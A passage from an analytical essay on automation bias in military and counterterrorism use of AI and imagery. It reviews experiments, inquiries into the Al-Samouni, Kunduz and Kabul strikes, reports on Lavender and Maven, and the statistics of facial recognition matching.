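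Those figures look lower than Holbrook's partly because the totals include trials in which a person's first answer already matched the AI's wrong advice, so the advice could not change it. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for the public), the public gave up about 35 per cent of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, and the cadets about 11 per cent. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. It suggests that young members of the public deferred substantially to the AI even when they could have checked its advice, though less than the 53 per cent implied by Holbrook's first experiment.

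Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and they conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This conclusion looks unreliable. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI adviser, which makes about 524 trials with AI advice. The calculation used 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include trials on which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected the advice. Such cases could account for most of the reported aversion.

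The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but hardly distinguished between AI and human analysts. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of good calibration. It would be one if the descriptions were true, but in this experiment they were unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The cadets had learned to respond to claims about testing, which are only as reliable as the testing that an agency or supplier has done.

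Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may help explain why the cadets showed about half as much automation bias as the public, but they say that they cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in many other ways. The cadets had chosen a military career and the academy had selected them. They knew more about AI, were more likely to study science or engineering, and were much better at the task before any advice arrived. They took part in May 2025, whereas the public had answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used modern AI tools. The cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a small course bonus.

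The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but it cannot separate the effect of training from those of selection, nationality or the three years between the surveys. None of the other factors in the model, including background in AI, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the gap between the groups remains unexplained. The result also does not support the earlier curve, although the model tested only for a straight-line relationship and included far fewer people. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign some cadets to it and compare them with cadets who had not yet received it.

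### When soldiers trusted the machine less

The best-known evidence against automation bias in war comes from *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI system that supports military targeting, then used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

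Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from an intelligence officer than when it came from an AI system, and that the difference was especially clear when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that the claim that soldiers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence because legal scholars have repeated it so often. He adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

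The experiments measured how approval of strikes varied with the source of the information, not whether participants accepted wrong advice. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan the same way. Military personnel would assess intelligence from AI or from human analysts, and the researchers would see whether the personnel deferred more to the AI.

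Suppose that officers consider 100 strikes proposed by human analysts and 100 proposed by an AI system, and that 50 in each group are justified. The officers approve 80 of the analysts' proposals and 70 of the AI's, including all the justified ones. They trust the AI less than they trust the analysts, so they are averse to it relative to human advice. But they also approve 20 of the 50 unjustified strikes it proposed, which means they still rely on it far too much when judged against the right decisions.

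The lower approval rate might also reflect sound judgement, if the AI system makes more mistakes than intelligence officers do. *Black Box Warfare* is therefore good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to an officer's, but much weaker evidence about how often they would approve mistaken advice from a machine.

The same difficulty affects its result on explanations. When participants received more detailed information, the gap between AI and human sources disappeared. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes this as a reduction in algorithmic aversion and says that explanations brought "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. According to a reader's comment under the post, the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each strike scenario. If only the second experiment included this data,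 the effect comes from comparing two experiments, and other differences between them could have contributed.

The result also does not show whether the explanations led to better decisions. They may have helped participants recognise sound recommendations, or made every recommendation more persuasive, including the bad ones. Only an experiment in which some of the explained recommendations are wrong can distinguish these two effects. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

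Some people may not use the machine's information at all. In a project for the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers put participants in realistic simulations where they had to decide whether to use lethal force. Input from an AI system made no detectable difference to their choices, and they relied on their own perception. The researchers, like most people in their field, had expected anyone who saw such data to give it at least some weight, but they concluded that people may not always do so.

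The lack of a detectable effect does not necessarily mean that participants were averse to the machine's advice. Someone watching a street for a gunman may never look at the screen, or may look and learn nothing new. Other features of the simulations could also have hidden an effect, and one recommendation from the pilot study was to control them more carefully. For a follow-up, the Australian Army Research Centre describes a choice-modelling experiment followed by open-ended questions about participants' reasons. Researchers use choice modelling to work out from people's choices how much weight they give to each piece of information.

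An experiment described by Brookings found that American service members can be sceptical about working alongside AI on the battlefield, and that their willingness to do so depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations. But what people say about AI may not predict how they use it. The West Point cadets were more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than humans, yet Kahn and colleagues found no significant relationship between attitudes to AI and following its wrong advice.

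### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict disappears once one looks at what each participant knew and what the researchers compared.

| | Participant's own evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory of an image on screen for 0.65 seconds | Accuracy before and after random advice |
| Klichowski | Two facts with no bearing on terrorism | Choices with and without AI advice |
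| Horowitz and Kahn | Features of an aircraft, sometimes hidden | Answers before and after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | Enough features to identify the aircraft | Cadets and public after wrong AI advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence about a proposed strike | Approval with AI and human sources |

Holbrook's volunteers followed a machine more than its reliability justified, while the Israeli personnel followed a machine less than they followed people. The same person could do both, so the findings don't conflict. Of these studies, only Horowitz and Kahn's and the later work on cadets varied both whether the adviser was human and whether the advice was correct, and they found little general preference for human or machine advice.

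Task difficulty explains some of the remaining difference. Holbrook's participants could not look at the evidence again, and they deferred mainly when they were unsure. The cadets could compare the aircraft with the guide, and they were good at it. But in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, harder rounds raised the rate of changed answers only modestly, by 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4.1 after human advice. People seem to rely more on any adviser, human or machine, when a task is hard.

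High stakes do not reliably make people sceptical. Shereshevsky expects them to, and the Israeli results fit his view, but Holbrook's volunteers deferred even after a reminder that children could die. All of these people knew that nobody would actually be killed. Both groups resisted the machine more when following it meant killing somebody. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and the Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow the AI when many bystanders would be hurt.

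Counterterrorism officers may face the opposite pressure, because an officer deciding whether to put a man on a watchlist is likely to fear that he might commit an attack if she clears him. The scepticism of soldiers about to approve a strike would then be a poor guide to her behaviour.

Neither experiment showed participants how good the adviser was. Horowitz and Kahn's practice rounds showed people only how good they were at the task themselves, and Klichowski's participants did not learn even that. People therefore had to rely on the opinion of the machine they already had, and military personnel may have heard more about the failures of such systems than students had. If participants had learned the correct answer after each round, an adviser that was wrong half of the time would probably have lost its influence quickly.

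Expertise is harder to assess because it can mean knowledge of AI or skill at the task, and the cadets had more of both. A study at the National Intelligence University by Hood (2023) suggests that expertise can have opposing effects. People who considered themselves non-experts were significantly more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when it presented them differently each time. Experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately with an AI that gave better explanations, but people who considered themselves experts were reluctant to engage with more sophisticated algorithms. The recommendations concerned user interface settings, a very different task from identifying a terrorist. If the pattern still holds for threats, experienced analysts would accept fewer false alerts but also dismiss more correct ones.

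People probably defer to a machine when they are unsure, cannot check its advice and have not seen it fail. They probably resist when they have good evidence of their own or when the machine recommends something they are reluctant to do. This is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways, and no single experiment has varied all of these conditions. It suggests that a security service cannot assume its analysts will behave like the Israeli soldiers. An analyst who must judge a stranger's intentions from a thin file is in some ways closer to Holbrook's volunteers, even if she is far more skilled than they were.

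### Missing evidence on working analysts

No published experiment appears to have measured how often working counterterrorism analysts accept a machine's wrong advice about a threat. The nearest evidence comes from people who resemble them in some way, such as the British officials who questioned an imaginary classifier's output, Hood's professionals, and the Israeli personnel.

The experiments also leave out several features of the analysts' work, including the rarity of real threats. Holbrook's images showed enemies and civilians in equal numbers, so the results cannot show whether analysts who see almost nothing but false alerts would come to dismiss them all or approve them routinely.

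None of these experiments tested omission errors, such as missing a courier who scored below the threshold. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not detect them, since participants could change their answer only after receiving advice.

The experiments were also shorter and involved fewer decisions than real use of these tools. Holbrook's participants made 12 decisions, and the cadets finished their whole survey in a median of 12 minutes, while an analyst may use the same tool for years. In Shereshevsky's example, a human-led process finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system could produce 50 in a day. A soldier who examines one recommendation carefully in an experiment might be less careful with the fiftieth of the day. Analysts can also usually ask for more information or postpone a decision, but participants in most of these experiments had to choose an answer immediately.

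An agency could fill part of this gap by planting test cases with known answers among its analysts' ordinary work. Each analyst would record her own view before seeing any advice, and the agency would attribute the same advice to software in some cases and to a colleague in others. It could then count how many wrong recommendations she accepted from each source and how many correct ones she rejected. This would work best for questions of identity, such as whether a traveller is the man on a list, because the agency can know the answer. To test predictions that someone will turn violent, it would have to use either old cases with known outcomes or invented ones, and an analyst might recognise both kinds.

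## Drone imagery and targeting systems in strikes that went wrong

Military inquiries sometimes record what trained people saw and said before a strike, under pressure that experiments cannot reproduce. Krebs (2023), in *Above the law*, studied four inquiries, two American and two Israeli, into attacks that killed civilians after people misread aerial images. She picked cases that had gone wrong and acknowledges that this leaves out decisions that such images improved, so her cases can show how reliance on aerial imagery fails but not how often it does.

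### Three kinds of problem

Krebs divides the problems into technical, cognitive and human-technical ones.

The technical problems come from the equipment, which can break down and has limits even when it works. A camera covers one area for a limited time, and zooming in on a suspect cuts out whatever is happening around him. Infrared sensors work in the dark because they detect heat, but they do not show colour, which matters when a flag or a red cross marks a building as protected.

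The cognitive problems are biases that affect people's judgement whatever their source of information. Besides anchoring and confirmation bias, Krebs discusses availability bias, in which people overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily recall, such as another rocket attack after one last week. Representativeness bias leads them to judge a scene by its resemblance to a familiar type, perhaps one from a training exercise.

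The human-technical problems arise when people and machines work together. They include automation bias and salience, the tendency of vivid moving pictures to draw attention away from speech and text. Krebs also describes objectification, in which the view from above removes the details that make someone a particular person, so an analyst sees only a category such as "adult male".

The main experiment she cites on salience is McGuirl, Sarter and Woods (2009), *Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task*. Eight incident commanders, who direct emergency responses, managed a simulated disaster. They had a video feed that imitated a drone's, as well as more traditional sources such as spoken messages and text. Nearly all of them missed important changes that the other sources reported but the video did not show. They also searched less widely for information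 and cross-checked less. Eight people is a very small sample, though, and the missed changes are evidence against the video only if the commanders would have noticed more without it.

In a field experiment, Tal Oron-Gilad and Yisrael Parmet had participants patrol behind an unmanned vehicle and gave some of them live video from it. Those with video were slower to get their bearings and respond to threats, and they reported a heavier workload. This suggests that video can distract people even if they don't trust it too much.

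These distinctions matter because the person watching has to infer what is happening from a camera image, which is not itself a prediction. An officer who ignores a radio message because she assumes the video shows everything important displays automation bias. Mistaking a spade for a rifle is a different error, because she has misread an image that may be accurate, and training her to distrust machines would do little to prevent it.

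### Firewood at the Al-Samouni house

On 4 January 2009, during an Israeli offensive in Gaza, soldiers ordered members of the extended Al-Samouni family to leave their homes and shelter in the house of a relative, Wa'el Al-Samouni. About 100 people gathered there, most of them women and children. Early the next morning, five men went outside to collect firewood for baking bread.

Officers in an Israeli war room received a grainy drone image of the five men and took the long objects the men were carrying for rocket-propelled grenades. The first projectile killed two of the men near the door. Within five minutes, two or three more hit the house itself, killing another 19 people and injuring 19.

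The image did not show the crowd inside the house. According to Krebs, the war room also had access to communications with the battalion on the ground, including information about the order to gather in that house. It is unclear from the army's inquiry whether anyone considered that information. The inquiry found that officers had misread the image. In 2012 the military prosecution closed the case without charges, concluding that nobody had killed the family knowingly, or through haste or negligence that would amount to a crime.

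No software labelled the firewood as a weapon. Krebs suggests that availability bias contributed, because Palestinian fighters had used rocket-propelled grenades in the preceding days. This is plausible, but the inquiry did not examine why the officers misread the image. Automation bias would be the right diagnosis if they had known the house was crowded and let a poor image outweigh that knowledge, but no public evidence shows that they did.

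Misreading the firewood also explains the first projectile better than the later ones. Even if the men had been carrying grenades, someone still had to decide to fire at a house, and the drone image could not show who was inside.

### The coordinates in Kunduz

The Kunduz attack is a better test because the aircraft recorded its crew's conversations. On the night of 2 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship flew to Kunduz, an Afghan city that the Taliban had seized days earlier. Afghan special forces planned to retake the national intelligence service's compound there. An American controller on the ground radioed the compound's coordinates to the aircraft so its crew could support the Afghan forces.

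U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) describes several technical failures. The crew took off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing materials. A communications system failed in flight, so an email giving the location of the city's main trauma hospital never arrived. After avoiding a threat from the ground, the aircraft flew a wider orbit, which made its sensors less accurate.

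When the crew entered the coordinates, the camera therefore pointed at an empty field. The crew noticed a large complex about 300 metres away and asked if this was the target. The controller checked with the American ground commander, who checked with the Afghans, and 15 seconds later the controller confirmed it. None of the Americans on the ground could see the complex, which was the hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

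The aircraft later moved directly over the city, where its sensors worked better. The operator of the television camera entered the same coordinates again, and this time the camera pointed to a different compound, which was the real target. He told the rest of the crew and asked them to be "100% sure" before declaring anyone hostile. The navigator replied "Copy", and the pilot did not respond.

The controller then said he had "great confidence" in the coordinates. The navigator told him they led to an open field, although they no longer did, and asked for a description instead. The controller described a compound with an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate on the north side. Investigators noted that this description matched a typical Afghan urban area. The hospital had a covered entrance on its north side, while the real target had a vehicle gate only on the south, so the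 crew settled on the hospital.

The crew overrode coordinates that pointed to the right building. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that after the camera operator's discovery, the crew relied solely on the verbal description, which the Afghans had given through an interpreter. General John Campbell, who commanded the American forces, said that the crew "remained fixated on the physical description", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*.

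The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes, saw no hostile act, and then fired 211 rounds over half an hour. MSF staff began calling American officials 11 minutes after the firing started, but the firing continued for another 19. Investigators counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later raised the number to 42.

The crew distrusted the coordinates, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. If they had trusted the targeting system once it was working properly, they would have aimed at another building. They had some reason for doubt, because the same coordinates had earlier led to a field, but the camera operator had explained that the aircraft was now closer. Anchoring fits better, since they found the hospital first and never fully abandoned it as the target. Confirmation bias probably also helped them see a covered entrance as an arch.

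The ground commander made a similar mistake. He said he believed the Afghan convoy had halted near its target and was under fire. Tracking data and the aircraft's video both correctly placed it about nine kilometres away, and nobody was attacking it.

The crew did not have the military's no-strike list, which had included the hospital since October 2014. At least 35 people had received the hospital's location by email before the attack. No evidence shows that the crew took the absence of a warning as a sign that the building was a permissible target, which would have been an omission error. Investigators criticised them for not asking headquarters for the list when they knew that they lacked the usual information.

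The hospital had two MSF flags on its roof but did not display a red cross. In *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, an earlier essay for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, Krebs partly attributes the mistake to infrared sensors that could not show the hospital's red cross. She corrects this point in her 2023 article.

She also suggests that dependence on technology had weakened the crew's judgement, leaving them disoriented when systems failed. This may be true of the first minutes over the city, but it does not explain why they ignored a correct reading after the sensors recovered.

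### Eight hours of video in Kabul

American forces carried out their last drone strike in Afghanistan on 29 August 2021, three days after a deadly attack on Kabul airport. Intelligence reports had warned that the Islamic State's Afghan branch would strike the airport again using a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. Drones spotted a white Corolla arriving at a compound that analysts associated with the group, and followed it for about eight hours.

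The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who had worked for an aid organisation since 2006. The video showed him making stops around the city, picking up and dropping off passengers, and loading containers into the car. Analysts called his driving "evasive" and inferred from his careful handling of the containers, which held water, that they contained explosives. A motorcycle that appeared nearby seemed to fit the warning, and when Ahmadi parked in a courtyard and somebody shut the gate, analysts thought he had reached the place where the attackers would prepare.

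The missile killed ten people, seven of them children. Trees and an overhang had hidden part of the courtyard. One analyst noticed more movement from the house, but too late to react. According to Krebs, commanders had already approved the strike when a new intelligence report, not based on the video, warned that the target would delay his attack until the next day. Those involved went ahead because they did not want to lose sight of the car.

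Their fear of losing the car made sense if it carried a bomb. But waiting a day would also have given them time to look for other kinds of evidence, such as the car's number plate or the driver's identity. Krebs found no sign in the investigation that anyone had tried.

The military first called the attack a "righteous strike". After reporting by the *New York Times*, it accepted that all ten victims were civilians and attributed the mistake to execution errors and confirmation bias. It found no breach of the law, and the defence secretary decided not to punish any of the troops involved.

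Confirmation bias seems to be the right diagnosis. An invented calculation shows how much difference it could make. Suppose that Kabul has 10,000 white Corollas and one of them carries a bomb. A visit to a suspect compound is 100 times as likely for the bomber as for other drivers, which raises the odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Analysts then observe four more things, such as careful loading and frequent stops. If each is twice as likely for a bomber, the odds rise to

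(1/100) × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16/100

or a probability of about 14 per cent. But if an aid worker delivering water would behave in the same way, the four observations add nothing, and the probability is still about 1 per cent. (The calculation also assumes that the four observations are independent.) An analyst who already believes that the driver is a bomber will tend to count each of them as fresh evidence against him. More hours of video then give her more ordinary behaviour to misinterpret.

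Krebs argues that the video's vividness may also explain why the later report had so little effect. The report's small effect is the strongest evidence of over-reliance on imagery in the case. Still, time pressure and fear of another massacre could have led to the same decision without any special trust in the video.

### Lavender's list of suspects

Israel's Lavender system reportedly inferred who was a militant, a judgment that people had made themselves before the strikes on the Al-Samouni house and in Kabul. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the system had rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. His account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

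According to these officers, the army approved the system's wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

The army denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides therefore disagree about both what the system produced and how carefully people checked its output. Such a database could still be dangerous if officers treated its entries as a list of targets, but anonymous testimony alone cannot establish how often that happened.

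The reported 10 per cent error rate is a share of the people marked, not a false-positive rate like SKYNET's. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong to an armed group. The rate is weak evidence of the software's accuracy if staff checked the names against the same intelligence that the software had used.

A 20-second check of this kind would remove women from the list but not men who were wrongly marked. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

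If the officers' account is accurate, automation bias describes only part of the problem. An officer who had no reason to doubt a particular name and no time to investigate it was following a policy. The people who set that policy knew about the error rate and accepted it, so the uncertainty was not hidden from them. Their decision fits Krebs's claim that officials come to accept doubt as a sufficient basis for action. The Israeli experiment with a replica targeting system found no general preference for a machine's advice, but it does not settle the matter because its participants had time to think and no quota of targets.

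### Maven in Syria and Somalia

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, combines data from drones, satellites and other sources and uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and objects. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the programme's role in a 2019 attack in the Syrian village of Barisha. That role became public only this year, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

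American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of their surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

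Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal mistake was judging the people in it to be a threat, and Shabibi's account does not show whether the software's output indicated this or the commander inferred it. He may have given the vehicle more weight because a new system had found it, or he may equally have attacked any vehicle that close to the raid. Nobody can tell whether he deferred to the software without knowing what appeared on his screen.

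The case shows how a tool that fixes omission errors can create opportunities for other mistakes. When software finds vehicles that people would have overlooked, someone has to decide whether each one is dangerous. If the evidence for that decision does not improve, better detection can lead to more attacks on harmless people.

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, after engineers trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after its introduction and that he found no evidence of the reduction its advocates had claimed. The Intercept published a version of his report as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

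The timing does not show that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Strikes also became more frequent, rising from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019 by the US military's count. Either change could have raised civilian deaths even without AI. The number of strikes Maven aided also remains secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with the rest.

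A fairer measure would be the number of civilians killed per strike. Suppose that 40 strikes kill 10 civilians in one year and 60 strikes kill 12 in the next. Deaths have risen by a fifth, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.25 to 0.2. An advocate of the software could call this an improvement, but a critic could reply that the software found the targets for the 20 extra strikes, so the total matters more. Judging between them would require knowing how many strikes would have taken place without Maven.

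Shabibi's finding is therefore much better evidence against the claim that AI made strikes safer than for the claim that it made them more dangerous. Those who say the technology protects civilians should have to prove it, because they have access to the secret records.

### Does blaming the technology clear the people?

Krebs uses military inquiries to support her claim that technology is blamed for human decisions, which she calls an accountability gap. If an inquiry looks no further than a misleading image or a broken device, the armed forces also learn little that could prevent the next mistake.

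The Al-Samouni case best supports Krebs's argument. A United Nations mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone concluded that Israel had attacked the house intentionally and that this might be a crime against humanity. In 2011, while the Israeli investigation was still under way, Goldstone withdrew that conclusion, writing that the shelling apparently resulted from a commander misreading a drone image. Krebs objects that he treated the decision-makers as blameless merely because a technological error had been suggested. Her criticism of his reasoning is fair, although the new explanation was relevant to whether the attack was intentional.

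She also cites a 2017 Australian airstrike in Mosul that killed two civilians and injured two children. The Australian military had video from a drone and from its own aircraft. It acknowledged the casualties but identified no faulty action or process. It did not publish the causes of the error, so outsiders could not tell whether the images had contributed.

The Kunduz attack fits Krebs's argument less well. She writes that the inquiry attributed the attack mainly to technical malfunctions, but CENTCOM (2016), the US military command responsible for Afghanistan, blamed "a combination of human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures". It identified 16 people, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. The penalties included removal from command and letters of reprimand, which can end an officer's chances of promotion.

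CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that senior commanders chose administrative penalties over criminal charges because the errors were unintentional and because of mitigating factors such as equipment failures. Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There's More To The Story* (2016) objected to the emphasis on technology, pointing out that the crew had ignored a warning and the rules of engagement.

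The Kabul inquiry blamed a human bias, and still nobody was punished. This suggests that the gap Krebs describes does not depend on technology. People avoid punishment when an inquiry finds that they made an honest mistake, and a misleading image is one of several possible reasons for that finding.

### When an honest mistake is lawful

The law of armed conflict judges an attack by what the people responsible could reasonably believe from the information available to them at the time. This protection is reasonable because commanders have to act before all the facts are in. If the law judged them by the outcome, an officer who had taken every sensible precaution could be punished for bad luck. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war accepts that people may attack a target despite some doubt.

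An honest belief must also be reasonable, and attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. In an Israeli case on targeted killings, Justice Dorit Beinisch wrote that the information identifying a target must be "well based, strong, and convincing". The American manual says that being a man of military age is not enough evidence that someone is a legitimate target.

An attack can break the law without being a war crime. CENTCOM reported that some personnel involved in the Kunduz strike had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but it reserved the term "war crimes" mainly for intentional acts. No one involved knew that the building was a hospital. Yet U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that the ground commander had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement, because he authorised an offensive attack when he had permission only for self-defence. His mistake about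 the building does not excuse that decision, because it would have been a breach even if the crew had hit the intended target.

The phrase "information available at the time" creates a further difficulty, because an army chooses what information its officers will have. In July 2014, Israeli missiles killed four boys aged 10 and 11 on a beach in Gaza after drone operators identified them as Hamas fighters. Journalists' photographs from the ground clearly showed children, but Israel's attorney general held that the law must judge the attack from the position of the person who approved it, who had relied on aerial images. A military expert consulted by the state said it was very difficult to tell from those images that the figures were not adults.

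That opinion helps to excuse the officers, but Krebs points out that it raises the question of why the army relied on the images as its main check for civilians if no one could tell a ten-year-old from a fighter in them. The operators had doubts about where the military compound ended and the public beach began. After the first missile killed one boy, they raised these doubts by radio but apparently got no answer. The second missile killed the other three boys as they ran.

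An individual operator could not have fixed most of this. Krebs therefore proposes "organisational responsibility" for errors that involve technology. In the Lieber Institute essay, she argues that holding the organisation accountable instead of individuals would encourage people to report their own mistakes without fear of retaliation. Investigators of the beach attack would then have to ask who chose the sensor, what the army knew about its limits and why nobody answered the radio.

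Some of the response to Kunduz already followed this approach by addressing failures that reprimanding the crew would not have fixed. CENTCOM reports that aircraft now have the no-strike list on board before take-off, so crews depend less on a working radio link. More than 9,000 people received extra training on the rules for using force. The military also paid more than 170 individuals and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

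But shifting responsibility to the organisation could widen the gap Krebs wants to close. A ministry can accept blame, pay compensation and leave the same people in charge. Krebs says little about who would investigate the organisation or what penalties it would face, and in the cases she studied, the armed forces mostly investigated themselves. Her proposal would be stronger if it added to individual responsibility rather than replacing it. In Kunduz, for example, the organisation was responsible for the missing list, but one officer decided to order the attack without authority.

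## Facial recognition in the search for terrorism suspects

Two photographs either show the same man or they do not, whereas whether the driver in Kabul meant to attack anyone was a matter of judgement. As with Europe's passenger matches, an officer can often settle whether a facial match is correct by checking other records.

### From a face to a score

The program finds the face in a picture, and a neural network converts the face into a template, typically a list of several hundred numbers. No single number corresponds to a simple feature such as the length of the nose. Developers train the network on many photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

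A second calculation compares two templates. In a common method, the program scales each template to the same length, multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

If templates had only two numbers each, comparing (0.6, 0.8) with (0.8, 0.6) would give a score of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while comparing (0.6, 0.8) with (1, 0) would give 0.6. Suppliers may rescale the result, so a score of 0.8 in one product may not mean the same as 0.8 in another. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, some police systems that scan crowds ignore scores below 0.6.

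A facial recognition score measures how similar two lists of numbers are, each computed from a picture of a face. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean there is an 80 per cent chance that the pictures show the same person. To convert the score into a probability, an analyst needs to know how often pairs of pictures of the same person score that high, and how often pairs of different people do. The analyst also needs the base rate, which is the chance, before any comparison, that the two pictures show the same person.

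### One traveller, a database and a crowd

Suppose that 95 per cent of same-person pairs score at least 0.8, and that one in 10 million different-person pairs do. At an airport gate, the program compares a traveller with the photograph in his passport. Most travellers carry their own passports, so a score above 0.8 makes it almost certain that he is the holder. (A careful impostor would borrow a passport from someone who looked like him, and the figure for random pairs would then be too optimistic.)

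A detective with a picture of an unknown man has to search a database because she has no claimed identity to check. British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory. With the invented error rates above, searching them all would produce an average of 1.9 false matches and, if there is an even chance that the database holds one picture of the man, 0.475 correct ones. Over many such searches, only one match in five would be right, even though each had the same score that was nearly conclusive at the airport.

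If the person sought is not among the N faces searched and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, where f is the chance of a false match in each comparison.

| Faces searched | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 9.5% |
| 19 million | 85% |

Scanning a crowd multiplies the comparisons again, because the program compares every passer-by with everyone on a watchlist. If 100,000 people walk past a camera linked to a list of 10,000, the program makes a billion comparisons and, at the same error rate, produces about 100 false alerts.

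Real systems can do much better than this. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, with a false-positive rate of 0.0003 per cent. Ten false alerts at that rate imply that the cameras scanned about 3.3 million faces. But they correctly picked out about one face in every 1,600, so people on the police's list were not especially rare. If the list had held only terrorism suspects, and the cameras had flagged the ten who walked past, the same ten false alerts would have been half of all alerts.

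These are the police's own figures, and they cannot show how many wanted people the cameras missed. In a later trial in Croydon, the force counted one false alert among almost half a million faces, but it had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* appeared. Essex Police paused its live cameras after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

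### The nearest lookalike

Some systems return a fixed number of faces, ranked by similarity, however low the scores are. A search for a man who is not in the database then produces a full list with his nearest lookalike at the top. An analyst who assumes that he must be on the list will be choosing among innocent people. A similarity threshold allows a search to return no faces, but an empty list gives investigators no leads, so they have a reason to want the threshold low.

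A larger database also contains closer lookalikes. The closest stranger among 19 million faces could pass for the suspect's brother, whereas the closest among 1,000 may resemble him only vaguely. The reviewer therefore sees the faces that are hardest to tell apart, so her errors are not independent of the software's.

The clearest terrorism case of this kind involved a fingerprint. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI searched its database for a print found on a bag of detonators and received 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners and an outside expert all attributed the print to him, but their checks were not independent. He spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the two prints were unusually similar, which contributed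 to the mistake, and that examiners had begun to see details in the blurred print that they had first noticed in Mayfield's.

Poor images make facial recognition less accurate, because blur removes details that distinguish faces. Suppose that using a bad CCTV still lowers the share of same-person pairs scoring above 0.8 from 95 to 50 per cent, and raises the rate of false matches from one in 10 million to one in 2 million. The database search above would then produce 38 false matches for every correct one, so fewer than 3 per cent of its matches would be right.

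Facial recognition also depends on the quality of the photographs in the database. A review in Scotland found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. Only 2 per cent of Police Scotland's searches found a potential match. In one search, however, officers matched a sexual assault suspect's messaging-app picture to a custody photograph more than 20 years old, according to the BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software*.

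### How well people check a match

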